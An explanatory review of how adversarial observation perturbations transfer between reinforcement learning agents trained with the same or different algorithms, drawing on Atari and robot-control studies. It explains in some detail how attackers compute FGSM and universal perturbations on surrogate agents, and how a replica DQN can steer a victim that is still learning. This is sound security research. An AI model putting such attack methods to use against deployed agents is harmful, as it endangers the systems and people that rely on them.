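# Transfer of adversarial attacks between reinforcement learning agents trained with the same and with different algorithms

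## What is a transferred attack on a reinforcement learning agent, and what is an algorithm family?

An adversarial attack on a reinforcement learning agent is a small change to what the agent observes, computed to make it act badly. The attacker does not always need access to the target agent, because a change computed on another agent trained for the same task can also mislead the target. Researchers call this transfer. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, demonstrated it on four Atari games and found that attacks did more harm when both agents were trained with the same algorithm than with different ones.

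Two claims based on that finding are easy to confuse. The first is that attacks transfer better between agents trained with the same algorithm. The second is that they transfer better between agents trained with algorithms from the same family. If the second is true, an attack computed on an A2C agent should hurt a PPO agent more than a DQN agent, because A2C is more closely related to PPO than to DQN. An experiment can support the first claim without testing the second.

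Here, the perturbation is the change an attacker computes, the source agent ("surrogate" in many papers) is the agent used to compute it, and the victim is the agent under attack. Attackers can tamper with rewards, actions or the environment, as the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes, but the transfer experiments mostly perturb the observations of agents that have finished training.

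### An agent playing Pong

In Pong, an Atari table-tennis game, each side moves a paddle up and down. At every step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward of +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one and 0 otherwise. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the observation is the last four screens, each converted to greyscale and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 28,224 numbers in total. The agent gets four screens because a single one would show where the ball is but not where it is heading. It cannot see the emulator's internal state.

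The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A policy π maps an observation to either a single action or a probability for each action. The state-value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action-value function Q(s, a), or Q-value, is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage of a is the difference Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better that action is than what the policy would do on average.

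### What the algorithms learn, and from which data

DQN (deep Q-network), the algorithm of the 2013 Atari paper, trains a network to predict Q-values, with one output for each legal action. It has no separate policy, so the trained agent takes the action with the highest predicted value, called the greedy action. During training, the agent stores its experience in a replay buffer, and each update uses 32 examples drawn from it at random. In the original experiments, the buffer held the latest million frames. Much of that data comes from older versions of the agent. DQN is therefore off-policy, meaning that it learns about the greedy policy from data that other policies produced.

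*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia et al., 2016) introduced A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which does not use a replay buffer. Its network has two outputs on top of shared layers, a probability for each action (the actor) and an estimate of V(s) (the critic). Several copies of the agent play in parallel, and because they are in different situations, their combined data is less correlated. DQN reduces this correlation by sampling randomly from its buffer. Each A3C update uses only the few steps just played and makes an action more probable if its estimated advantage was positive and less probable if it was negative. A2C is the variant in which the parallel copies update synchronously.

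TRPO (trust region policy optimization) also learns action probabilities from fresh play. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), each update can change the policy only up to a fixed limit, measured by the average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the old and new policies. PPO (proximal policy optimization) also restrains policy changes, but with a simpler method. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced its objective, which clips the ratio between an action's new and old probability so that moving the ratio far from 1 brings no further gain in the objective. This makes it safe to train on each fresh batch several times before discarding it.

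DQN is unsuited to robot control because a motor torque can take any value in a range, and DQN cannot compare infinitely many actions. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) instead uses a replay buffer to train an actor, which outputs a single action, and a critic, which estimates that action's Q-value. DDPG tends to overestimate values, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) notes. Its successor, TD3, counters this with a second critic. SAC (soft actor-critic) also uses a replay buffer and critics, but it learns a random policy, with a bonus for staying random.

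An algorithm family is a set of algorithms that learn the same kind of output in a similar way. DQN and its variants make up the value-based family. A2C, A3C, TRPO and PPO make up the on-policy actor-critic family, where "on-policy" means the data come from the current policy. DDPG, TD3 and SAC are off-policy actor-critic methods.

### Where the boundaries are disputed

This grouping is a convention, and several algorithms don't fit neatly into one family. DDPG is the clearest example. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), which introduced DDPG, calls it an off-policy actor-critic algorithm, whereas *A review on deep reinforcement learning for fluid mechanics* (2021) treats it as a version of DQN for continuous actions. Both descriptions are fair, because DDPG resembles PPO in its output but DQN in its data and its critic. A study that counts DDPG-to-PPO transfer as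 transfer within a family of "policy methods" will therefore get different totals from one that counts it as transfer between families.

Training data alone also do not determine an algorithm's family. The A3C paper also reports Q-learning agents trained without a replay buffer, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes ACER, an actor-critic method that has one. The survey defines an actor-critic algorithm as one that learns both a policy and a state-value function. By that definition, the original TRPO is not an actor-critic method, because it estimated Q-values from sampled returns and not with a learned critic. It belongs in the same family as A2C and PPO because it learns the same output from the same kind of data.

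The line between "same algorithm" and "same family" is not firm either. *A2C is a special case of PPO* (Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022) shows that PPO computes exactly the same gradient as A2C if it passes over each batch only once and does not split it up. The old and new policies are then still identical when PPO computes the gradient, so the ratio between them is 1 and clipping it has no effect. Huang and colleagues checked this on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, by giving PPO the optimizer, learning rate, five-step batches and other settings of A2C. After 3,000 steps, the two programs had produced the same model.

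With their usual settings, PPO collects 128 steps per update on Atari while A2C collects 5, and PPO also normalizes the advantages and reuses the data. But these are differences of degree, and two PPO agents with different settings may have less in common than an A2C agent and a suitably configured PPO agent. A result for transfer from A2C to PPO therefore depends on PPO's settings.

### How the attacker computes a perturbation

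The workhorse of this literature is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which came from work on image classifiers. Let x be the observation, θ the network's weights, and J(θ, x, y) a loss that is high when the network does badly, where y is the network's output. The input gradient ∇ₓJ is the list of slopes of that loss with respect to every number in the observation. FGSM moves every number by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

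$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

A small perturbation η raises the loss by roughly the sum of each input number's change times the slope of the loss with respect to that number. If no single change may exceed ε (a limit on the ℓ∞-norm), an attacker maximizes this sum by changing every number by ε, with the same sign as its slope.

Other limits give other perturbations, and Huang, Papernot and colleagues tested two. Write d for the count of numbers in the observation.

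- Under a limit on the ℓ2-norm, the Euclidean length of η, the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient itself: $\eta = \epsilon\sqrt{d}\;\nabla_x J/\lVert\nabla_x J\rVert_2$.
- Under a limit on the ℓ1-norm, the sum of all absolute changes, the attacker has a total budget of εd and spends it on the numbers with the steepest slopes, changing each as far as its range allows.

For the Atari observation, d is 28,224. With ε = 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the ℓ1 budget is about 28, enough to turn about 28 pixels from black to white. In one Pong example, this attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the point. The ℓ∞ attack at the same ε changes every pixel, but by so little that the change disappears when the image is stored with the usual 256 brightness levels. The attacker must therefore alter the input after it has been converted for the network,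 which is a strong assumption about access even when the victim's weights are secret.

Attacks with the same ε can still differ in strength. Every perturbation that satisfies the ℓ∞ limit also satisfies the ℓ2 limit, and every one that satisfies the ℓ2 limit also satisfies the ℓ1 limit. To a first approximation, the ℓ1 attacker can therefore never do worse than the other two, and a comparison between norms at one ε partly reflects the larger set of perturbations available to it.

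### A loss without a correct answer

An image classifier has true labels, and the attacker can raise the loss against them. Nobody supplies an agent with the correct move for each screen of Pong. The usual way out is to assume that the agent plays well and to take its own preferred action, a*, as the label. For a policy that outputs probabilities the loss is then

$$J = -\log \pi(a^* \mid x),$$

and raising it makes the agent less inclined to do what it was about to do. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) takes its label from the source model's own output in the same way.

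DQN needs one more step because a tiny change to the observation almost always leaves its greedy action the same, so the gradient of that choice is zero nearly everywhere. Huang, Papernot and colleagues apply a softmax to the Q-values, which turns them into pseudo-probabilities $y_a = e^{Q(x,a)} / \sum_b e^{Q(x,b)}$. They use the softmax only to compute the attack, and the agent still plays greedily.

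Both kinds of agent then yield a gradient of one form. If z_a stands for the Q-value of action a, or in a policy network for the score that enters its softmax, differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_a y_a \,\big(\nabla_x z_a - \nabla_x z_{a^*}\big).$$

The attack raises the scores of the rival actions relative to the preferred one and gives most weight to the closest rivals. The meaning of the scores, z, differs between the families. In a DQN, they are predictions of return, in points. In a policy network, only the differences between scores matter, and they are the log-odds of choosing one action over another. The attack treats a DQN's differences in points as log-odds for convenience, although DQN's training doesn't give them that meaning. The loss doesn't directly use the critic of an A2C or PPO agent.

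### From source agent to victim

Suppose the victim is a PPO agent playing Pong and the attacker has trained an A2C agent on the same game. The attacker intercepts four screens, x, from the emulator and runs them through the A2C agent, which gives "up" the highest probability. The attacker computes the input gradient of the A2C agent's loss with "up" as the label, uses it to build the perturbation η, and passes x + η to the PPO agent. If the PPO agent would have moved up on the clean screens and now moves down, the perturbation has transferred. The game continues from that move, and the attacker repeats the procedure on the new screens.

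The label here comes from the source agent. If the A2C source agent would move up where the PPO victim would stay put, the attack works against an action the victim was not going to take. The attacker also computes every gradient on screens produced by the victim's play, which may be unlike any in the source agent's training. Success depends on how the victim responds to a direction chosen for another network, and so partly on gradient alignment, the degree to which the two agents' input gradients point the same way.

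Four cases follow from the relation between the two agents.

| Case | Source agent and victim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | The source agent is the victim itself | PPO agent attacked through its own weights |
| Same-algorithm transfer | Separately trained agents, one algorithm | PPO to another PPO agent |
| Same-family transfer | Different algorithms of one family | A2C to PPO |
| Cross-family transfer | Algorithms of different families | A2C to DQN |

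Many studies do not separate the cases this finely. Huang, Papernot and colleagues, using DQN, TRPO and A3C, compare transfer "across policies", which is same-algorithm transfer, with transfer "across algorithms", which pools everything else. For an A3C victim, the pool therefore mixes TRPO sources from its own family with DQN sources from outside it. The pool is purely cross-family only for a DQN victim. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025), a study of robot policies that learn by imitating demonstrations, draws a similar line between "grey-box" attacks, where the attacker knows the algorithm but not the weights, and "black-box" attacks from other algorithms. A gap between two such groups is evidence about single algorithms, but the claim about families depends on whether A2C-to-PPO transfer resembles PPO-to-PPO transfer or A2C-to-DQN transfer, which the gap does not show.

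### How researchers score an attack

The most common yardstick is the return under attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* reports the average undiscounted return over ten runs, and *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports cumulative reward for DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO agents in Breakout. To compare victims that start from different scores one needs the return drop, the loss as a share of the return without attack:

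$$\text{return drop} = \frac{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{attack}}}{R_{\text{clean}}}$$

Return drop can exceed 100 percent when scores can be negative. A Pong agent that falls from +20 to −20, for example, has a return drop of 200 percent. Definitions also vary. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, averages the return over a range of perturbation sizes and divides by the task's maximum score of 1,000, not by the agent's clean score. An agent that earns 900 points with or without the attack would therefore show a "Transfer Drop" of 0.1.

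Other researchers measure transfer by counting changed actions. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, computed FGSM perturbations on a network that imitated the victim and counted how often the victim's action changed in CartPole episodes of 500 steps. For an A2C victim, imitated from 5,000 observations, the action changed in an average of 156 steps, or 31 percent. An imitating network of this kind fits none of the transfer cases neatly, because it learns partly through a Q-learning loss but from the victim's own behaviour. The share of changed actions shows directly whether a perturbation transfers, but not how much it reduces the agent's reward. In Pong, for example, a wrong move may lose the point if the ball is about to reach the agent, but may have no effect on the score if the ball is travelling away.

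Another measure is the share of states that defeat one agent and also defeat another. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) call this the transferable ratio in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*. They searched for slightly altered robot positions from which a given controller ends in an unsafe state, such as a fall, and then started other controllers from the same positions. For a simulated hopping robot, 13 percent of the states that defeated the A2C controller also defeated the PPO controller. But their attack alters the robot's actual state, not just what the controller observes. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that is already toppling may fall whatever its controller does. Every such state raises the ratio even if the two controllers have nothing in common.

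## Do attacks on Atari agents transfer better within an algorithm?

On the Atari evidence, attacks transfer better between agents trained with the same algorithm. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations did the most damage when computed on the victim itself, less when computed on another agent trained with the same algorithm, and least when computed on an agent trained with a different one. This doesn't settle whether attacks also transfer better within a family of algorithms, because the published curves appear to mix source agents from inside and outside the victim's family. Later work on DQN, A2C and PPO has not clearly resolved this.

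There was reason to doubt that attacks would transfer between agents at all, because a reinforcement learning agent collects its own training examples by playing, whereas an image classifier learns from a fixed set. Both the algorithm and the agent's random starting weights affect which screens it sees during training. Two agents could therefore reach the same score in Pong by relying on quite different features of the screen, and a perturbation aimed at the features one agent uses might not fool the other.

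### Three algorithms on one network

Huang and colleagues trained DQN, TRPO and A3C agents on Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command. All the agents used the network from the 2013 DQN paper, which has a layer of 16 filters that scan the screens in patches of 8 by 8 pixels, a layer of 32 filters that scan the result in patches of 4 by 4, and a layer of 256 units before the output. They also all took four greyscale screens as input and repeated each chosen action for four frames. A difference in network shape therefore could not explain why an attack might fail to transfer from DQN to TRPO.

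For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random weights. They kept at most three, all of which had to perform within 80 percent of the maximum score over the last ten training iterations. Some selection of this kind is sensible because the attack treats the source agent's preferred action as the correct one, so a source that plays badly provides a poor label, and a victim that plays badly has little return to lose. But only one A3C agent qualified in Seaquest, so transfer between A3C agents could not be measured in that game.

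In games where three agents qualified for every algorithm, the victims trained with each algorithm have six pairings with a source trained with the same algorithm (three victims, each with two possible sources) and 18 with a source trained with a different one. Huang and colleagues tested all of these pairings, using FGSM under each of the three norm limits and at several values of ε.

### How the damage fell with distance from the victim

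In many cases, a white-box attack using an ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.001 cut the victim's return by half or more. Perturbations computed on another agent trained with the same algorithm were less effective, and those computed on an agent trained with a different algorithm were the least effective. Even these lowered the return significantly in most games, particularly at larger ε.

The paper plots these results as curves of return against ε and gives no numbers for the gaps between them. Its text establishes that an attack does less damage when the attacker trains the wrong kind of source agent, but not how much less.

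Huang and colleagues describe the order as what "one might expect", because the attack gets weaker as the attacker knows less about the victim. This is a fair description of the attacker's position, but it doesn't explain the order. The attacker's knowledge affects the perturbation only through the choice of source agent, so an attacker who picked the right algorithm by luck would do just as well as one who knew it. The paper doesn't explain why two networks' weak points should be more alike when the same algorithm trained both.

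The order nearly disappeared for ℓ1 attacks. For most combinations of game and algorithm, an ℓ1 perturbation from a different algorithm was almost as effective as a white-box one. The fake ball that such an attack can draw in Pong may well mislead any agent that has learned to follow the ball. Another possible explanation is that the ℓ1 attacks were the strongest of the three at a given ε, and returns have a floor, which in Pong is −21. Once a white-box attack has driven a victim to the floor, any weaker attack that also gets it there looks equally effective. Distinguishing these explanations would require perturbations small enough to keep the victim's return above the floor.

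How much a shared algorithm helps transfer depends on the attack as well as on the agents. In the ℓ1 results alone, the source agent's algorithm seems to make little difference to transfer.

### What else the same-algorithm agents shared

Two agents with the same algorithm in this experiment had more in common than the algorithm.

| | Pair with the same algorithm | Pair with different algorithms |
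|---|---|---|
| Game and screen processing | Same | Same |
| Layout of the hidden layers | Same | Same |
| Random starting weights | Different | Different |
| Screens seen in training | Different | Different |
| Training settings | Same | Different |
| Software | Same | Different |

The TRPO agents were trained with a version of rllab, a research toolkit, while the DQN and A3C agents came from two outside code bases. TRPO and A3C agents each trained for 200 million steps. DQN agents trained for two days, and the paper doesn't report how many steps they took. Each code base has its own optimizer, learning rate and batch size, and any of these differences could make two networks less alike.

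Part of the measured gap may come from settings rather than the learning rule. The two are hard to separate anyway, because PPO with suitable settings computes the same update as A2C. A useful control would be a pair of A3C agents with different learning rates, batch sizes and software, which Huang and colleagues did not include. If attacks between those two agents transferred as badly as attacks from TRPO to A3C, these smaller choices would explain the gap better than the choice of algorithm.

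In the harder case, the paper describes an attacker who knows neither the victim's training algorithm nor its settings. The table shows that every source agent still had the victim's network layout and saw the screens in the same format. An attacker who had to guess these as well would probably do worse, so the results for different algorithms are best read as measuring transfer between agents that differ only in training.

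A3C might be closer to DQN in this experiment than the usual grouping by family suggests. In the A3C agents, the policy and the value estimate shared every layer except the last, so the hidden layers learned to support predicting return as well as choosing actions. DQN's hidden layers also learn to support predicting return.

### Why the curves cannot test the family claim

The transfer figures appear to pool all sources with a different algorithm in one curve. For a TRPO victim, if every source counts equally and w is the share of A3C agents in the pool, the curve shows a return drop of

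$$D_{\text{different}} = w\,D_{\text{A3C}\to\text{TRPO}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{DQN}\to\text{TRPO}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks from other TRPO agents cut the victim's return by 60 percent, and attacks from a mixed group of three A3C and three DQN agents cut it by 40 percent on average. Two different results could produce the same curve for the mixed group. If attacks from A3C agents cut the return by 60 percent and attacks from DQN agents cut it by 20 percent, an A3C source would be as good as a TRPO one, and the family claim would be right. If both kinds of source cut it by 40 percent, only the exact algorithm would matter, and belonging to the same family would bring no advantage.

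The mix also varies between games because different numbers of agents qualified. With three A3C and three DQN agents, w is one half. Seaquest has only one A3C agent, so w would be one quarter there if three DQN agents qualified. A different-algorithm curve may therefore look weaker in one game than in another only because it includes fewer agents trained with algorithms related to the victim's.

Comparing victims still gives a rough test of whether algorithm family matters. DQN is the only algorithm in the pool without another from its family, so if family matters, the gap between same-algorithm and different-algorithm attacks should be wider for DQN victims. But DQN agents were also more susceptible to white-box attacks, especially to ℓ∞ perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and an agent that is fragile in general could show an unusual gap regardless of its family.

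Huang and colleagues tested attacks crafted on A3C agents and, separately, on DQN agents against TRPO agents in every game where both kinds of source agent were available. Plotting the results separately for each kind of source agent would have tested the family claim directly.

### Two DQNs with one set of memories

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, found that more than 70 percent of the perturbations they computed on one DQN also affected another. They used a Python version of Pong, not the Atari original. The agent played against an opponent of modest skill and could move its paddle up, move it down or keep it still.

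Behzadan and Munir stopped the DQN at regular intervals during training and drew 100 random observations from its replay buffer. For each observation, they picked an action other than the one the agent preferred and looked for a perturbation that would make the agent choose it. They used FGSM and JSMA, which changes the input pixels with the most influence on a chosen output. JSMA succeeded every time, while FGSM's success rate fell by about one percent for every 100,000 observations of training. They then trained another network of similar design on the same replay buffer and gave it the perturbed observations.

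The shared buffer makes this an unusually favourable case for transfer. The main reason to expect poor transfer between reinforcement learning agents is that each learns from its own play. Here both networks learned from the same stored screens, actions and rewards, much as two image classifiers learn from one dataset. They differed only in their random initial weights and the order of the examples. The test observations also came from that buffer. Two DQNs that had each played their own games would share less, so 70 percent is more likely to be near the top of the range for same-algorithm transfer than in the middle.

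There are other reasons not to rely on the exact figure. The paper does not define what counts as "affecting" the other network, and requiring a switch to the attacker's chosen action is a stricter test than requiring a switch to any other action. With 100 observations per test, a rate of 70 percent has a margin of error of about nine points either way. After the ordinary training run of about 1.5 million iterations, the agent won only 51 percent of the time, and an agent at that level may have many close decisions that a small perturbation can change. Behzadan and Munir report no comparison with random noise of the same size, which would have shown how many decisions change by chance.

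The experiment also includes no algorithm other than DQN. The 70 percent result shows that two DQNs can share most of their weak points, but an A3C agent trained on the same game might have shared just as many.

Behzadan and Munir hypothesized that a perturbation that misleads one DQN would also mislead other DQNs that approximate the same Q-function. If the shared Q-function causes the transfer, attacks may transfer less well to policy networks, which learn action probabilities instead of Q-values. But the result would look the same if the two DQNs shared features of the game, which a policy network could also learn. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing the attack on a victim that learned the same game without learning Q-values.

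They also used transfer to attack a DQN while it was still learning. The attacker first trained an agent to lose at Pong. While the victim learned, the attacker trained a replica DQN on the victim's observations and used it to compute perturbations that would steer the victim towards the losing agent's choices. The victim's reward soon fell below that of an undisturbed DQN and stayed there. This shows that an eavesdropper can obtain a shared set of experiences in practice, so the favourable case isn't purely artificial. However, the drop in reward is a poor measure of transfer. The victim was learning from perturbed screens throughout the attack, so its low reward reflects what it learned as well as how it reacted to each perturbation.

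### DQN, A2C and PPO in one study

A study with DQN, A2C and PPO agents could separate the two claims. It could attack a PPO agent with perturbations computed on an A2C agent, which is from the same algorithm family, and on a DQN agent, which is from a different one. Because both attacks target the same agent, its general fragility can't explain a difference in their success. However, one of the two source agents might still produce stronger perturbations regardless of the victim.

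*Precise key frames adversarial attack against deep reinforcement learning* (Fan and Hao, 2022) comes closest to this design. Its attack concentrates on selected frames. According to Wu and colleagues, who summarize the results in words, attacks designed for DQN remained substantially effective against A2C and PPO agents in strategy games. Attacks designed for A2C also markedly reduced the returns of agents trained with other algorithms, but they required more frequent strikes.

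Perturbations from DQN transferred well to A2C and PPO, which both belong to a different family from DQN. This counts against a strict barrier between families. Attacks from A2C needed extra strikes. If family matters, they should need fewer extra strikes against PPO than against DQN, but the summary groups the victims together and does not give the number of strikes for either. As it stands, the pattern looks more like a difference between source agents than an effect of family.

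The extra strikes also make the returns hard to compare. An attacker who perturbs twice as many frames can cause the same drop in return with perturbations that mislead the victim half as often. A fair comparison would fix the number of perturbed frames and compare returns, or fix the return and compare the number of frames. Timing also complicates the comparison, because an attack on selected frames can succeed by choosing the right moment as well as the right perturbation. In Pong, the moment before the ball reaches the paddle is critical for every agent, regardless of the training algorithm.

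Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, also studied DQN, A2C and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. They wanted to overcome a practical weakness of FGSM, which needs the complete observation before it can compute a perturbation. By then the agent has already stored the earlier screens, so the attacker would have to rewrite its memory. They instead used a universal perturbation, which the attacker computes in advance and adds to each new screen.

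To build a universal perturbation, the attacker records an episode of the victim's play and keeps the states in which the choice of action matters most. In the UAP-S variant, the attacker then goes through these states repeatedly, adjusting a single perturbation until it changes the victim's action in 95 percent of them or the number of passes reaches a limit. UAP-S cut the return by more than half in every combination of game and algorithm once ε reached 0.004. Random noise caused no significant drop. At ε = 0.01, every attack tested destroyed the victim's performance, except against the PPO agent in Freeway.

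These are all white-box results. The paper's "proxy agent" is a copy of the victim's own weights, not a separate source agent. Tekgul and colleagues left transferable universal perturbations to future work. They trained one agent per algorithm for each game, so their agents would have allowed comparisons across algorithms but not within an algorithm.

The missing transfer test would have been informative because a perturbation that works on nearly every screen must exploit something stable. The perturbation should fail on other agents if it exploits a quirk of one network's weights, but it should carry over, perhaps to all three algorithms, if it exploits something about how the game looks. How the attacker computes the perturbation could also matter. For A2C and PPO, the paper describes an attack that works through the critic, whereas Huang and colleagues attacked the action probabilities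 of their TRPO and A3C agents. A perturbation that targets A2C's value estimates might work better on a DQN agent than one that targets A2C's policy, because DQN chooses actions by their estimated values.

In Freeway, the PPO agent resisted even perturbations computed from its own weights, and in some episodes an attack changed only 20 to 30 percent of its actions. The A2C agent in the same game lost all its reward. If an attack failed to transfer from A2C to this PPO agent, that failure would therefore be weak evidence about how closely the two algorithms are related. Interpreting it would first require a comparison with the white-box attack on the same PPO agent. Two algorithms from one family can also produce agents with very different resistance, although with only one agent of each kind, the difference may be due to those two agents rather than to A2C and PPO.

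### Perturbations that do not transfer by design

*FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) later used perturbations to identify stolen agents. The owner of an agent needs a perturbation that misleads the original and modified copies of it, but not agents that others trained from scratch. An ordinary universal perturbation is unsuitable if it also misleads those independently trained agents.

The method starts with the owner's agent and several independently trained agents with the same network architecture. It searches for a universal mask, bounded in the ℓ∞-norm, that changes the actions of the owner's agent in almost any state without doing the same to the independent agents. Part of its objective raises the loss between the action the owner's agent would take on the clean screen and its action probabilities on the masked screen. The method also scores each candidate mask for non-transferability.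 The owner can produce many candidates by computing masks from different subsets of the recorded states.

*FLARE* shows that agents with the same architecture, trained on the same task, have some weak points in common and others unique to each agent. The transfer rate between two agents therefore depends on which weak points the attacker's method finds, and a method that looks for the unique ones can lower it. This fits Huang and colleagues' results, where ℓ1 perturbations transferred between algorithms far more easily than the average attack did.

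*FLARE* searches for masks that transfer poorly to independently trained agents, so their failure to transfer doesn't show that such agents share little, or how ordinary FGSM perturbations behave. If perturbations never transferred to independent agents, the owner would not need to include those agents in the search. To test whether attacks transfer better within a family of algorithms, one could sort the independent agents by algorithm and use the non-transferability score to check whether masks for an A2C agent are harder to keep from transferring to PPO agents than to DQN agents.

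### More recent work

*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, a more recent paper, compares universal perturbations across several imitation learning algorithms on robot tasks. Performance generally dropped most when the attack came from the same algorithm as the target. Attacks from other algorithms still did more damage than random perturbations in most cases, more clearly on the harder tasks. The Atari results had the same order, but in imitation learning the agent receives no reward and does not choose its own training data. If the algorithms all learned from the same demonstrations, attacks must transfer better within an algorithm for some reason besides agents with the same algorithm visiting similar states during training.

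## Does the pattern hold in robot control and in agents with world models?

Experiments in robot control don't show that attacks transfer better within an algorithm family. Xiong and colleagues tested each pair of algorithms separately, whereas the Atari curves pooled results across pairs. They found that attacks transferred almost completely from one on-policy actor-critic method to another, but little in the reverse direction. Among agents that learn a model of their environment, transfer depended heavily on the source agent, even though all the agents belonged to one family. None of these experiments compares two agents trained separately with the same algorithm, so they don't test the claim about same-algorithm transfer.

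### States that make a robot fall

Xiong and colleagues used one ready-made controller per algorithm for each of three robots in the PyBullet simulator: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Each robot has to stay upright and keep moving forward.

| Robot | On-policy actor-critic | Off-policy actor-critic | Largest change to the state (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | A2C, PPO, TRPO | None | 0.001 |
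| HalfCheetah | A2C, ACKTR, PPO, TRPO | DDPG, SAC | 0.02 |
| Ant | A2C, PPO | DDPG, SAC, TD3 | 0.0075 |

ACKTR is a relative of A2C with a more elaborate optimizer.

The attack starts from a run in which the controller keeps the robot safe. It picks a moment in that run, shifts quantities such as joint angles and velocities by at most ε, and lets the same controller continue. If the robot then breaks a safety rule, the shifted state counts as adversarial. The Ant breaks its rule when its body sinks below a set height, and the Hopper breaks its rule when it sinks too low or pitches too far.

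Random shifts rarely cause a failure. On the Hopper, they did so in fewer than 2 percent of tests for every controller. Xiong and colleagues therefore used Bayesian optimization, a search method suited to trials that take a lot of computation. After ten random trials, it fits a statistical model that predicts how close each state will bring the robot to a violation, and uses that model to choose the next 30 states to simulate. The search uses only the outcomes of simulations, not the controller's weights or gradients.

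The transferable ratio is then the share of these states that also defeat another of the robot's controllers.

### Ninety-eight percent one way, 13 percent the other

On the Hopper, 98 percent of the states that defeated the PPO controller also defeated the A2C controller, but only 13 percent of those that defeated A2C also defeated PPO. Of the states that defeated TRPO, 97 percent also defeated A2C and 23 percent also defeated PPO.

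All three Hopper controllers come from the on-policy actor-critic family, so these figures can't show whether transfer is weaker between families. They show that transfer within a family can range from rare to nearly complete. How closely two algorithms are related can't explain the asymmetry between A2C and PPO, because it is the same in both directions. Neither can any other symmetric measure, including gradient alignment.

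Part of the asymmetry may arise because more states defeat A2C than PPO. For example, if 100 states in a common pool defeated PPO and 750 defeated A2C, an overlap of 98 states would be 98 percent of the first set but only about 13 percent of the second. The random tests are consistent with this, since random shifts made the A2C controller fail 1.29 percent of the time and the PPO controller 0.41 percent. However, the adversarial states came from a search around different runs, not from a common pool, and the search found failures more often for PPO (5.27 percent of trials) than for A2C (2.18 percent).

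Even 13 percent is about 30 times the rate at which random shifts defeated the PPO controller. That comparison probably overstates the transfer, because the random tests started near PPO's own runs, whereas the transferred states came from A2C's. Two controllers can move the same robot with different gaits, and one that takes over from the other mid-stride may fall without any attack. Xiong and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but one could find out by starting the A2C controller from unshifted states in PPO's runs. If it often fell from those too, the 98 percent would be partly due to the change of gait.

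### Transfer across the family boundary

The Ant and HalfCheetah controllers come from two families, and two results stand out because transfer did not follow family membership. On the Ant, more than 78 percent of the states that defeated the DDPG controller also defeated each of the other four, including A2C and PPO from the other family. On the HalfCheetah, states that defeated the SAC controller seldom defeated any other, even DDPG, the only other one of the six from its family.

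These two results rule out a strict pattern in which attacks transfer within families but not between them. Attacks could still tend to transfer better within families. For example, ratios of 80 percent between families and 95 percent within one would both be above 78 percent. The three robots provide 28 ordered pairs of controllers from the same family and 28 from different families. Averaging the ratios for each group on each robot would test this tendency directly. Xiong and colleagues instead describe differences between robots, sources and victims.

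Transfer was generally lower on the HalfCheetah than on the other two robots, although its ε was the largest. The values of ε aren't really comparable between robots, because Xiong and colleagues set ε separately for each one, starting at 0.001 and raising it in small steps until 1,000 random tests produced at least one failure for every controller. Each robot's ε therefore depended on the controller that was hardest to upset. Comparing the 13 percent within a family on the Hopper with the 78 percent across families on the Ant would mix the effect of the algorithms with that of the robot and its ε.

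How often the source controller fails also seems to affect transfer. The Ant's DDPG controller failed in only 0.42 percent of random tests, the second-lowest rate of the five. The HalfCheetah's SAC controller failed in 4.40 percent, more than twice the rate of any other controller for that robot. A state that makes a robust controller fail is probably hard for most controllers, while a fragile controller also fails in states that others can handle. TRPO on the Hopper is an exception. It failed random tests slightly more often than A2C, yet A2C also failed in nearly all the states that made TRPO fail. Separating the effects of source, victim and algorithm family would require results for every source-victim pair, and preferably several controllers per algorithm.

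### How far these results apply to observation attacks

Because this attack changes the robot's real state, some of the transfer may come from states that no controller could recover from. Xiong and colleagues also built a defence that detects dangerous states and switches to a backup controller. It prevented 97.8 percent of the attacks on the Hopper's PPO controller and 94.3 percent of those on the Ant's DDPG controller. If the states in the transfer test were similar, far too few were unrecoverable to explain transfer rates of 98 percent and more than 78 percent.

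But the backup controller was trained specifically to recover from danger. A state it can recover from may still be too difficult for any ordinary controller, in which case transfer reflects the difficulty of the state more than a weakness the two controllers share. An attack on observations is different because it endangers the robot only if the victim responds badly to the altered observations. The search also uses no gradients, so high transfer here is not evidence that the two controllers' input gradients are aligned.

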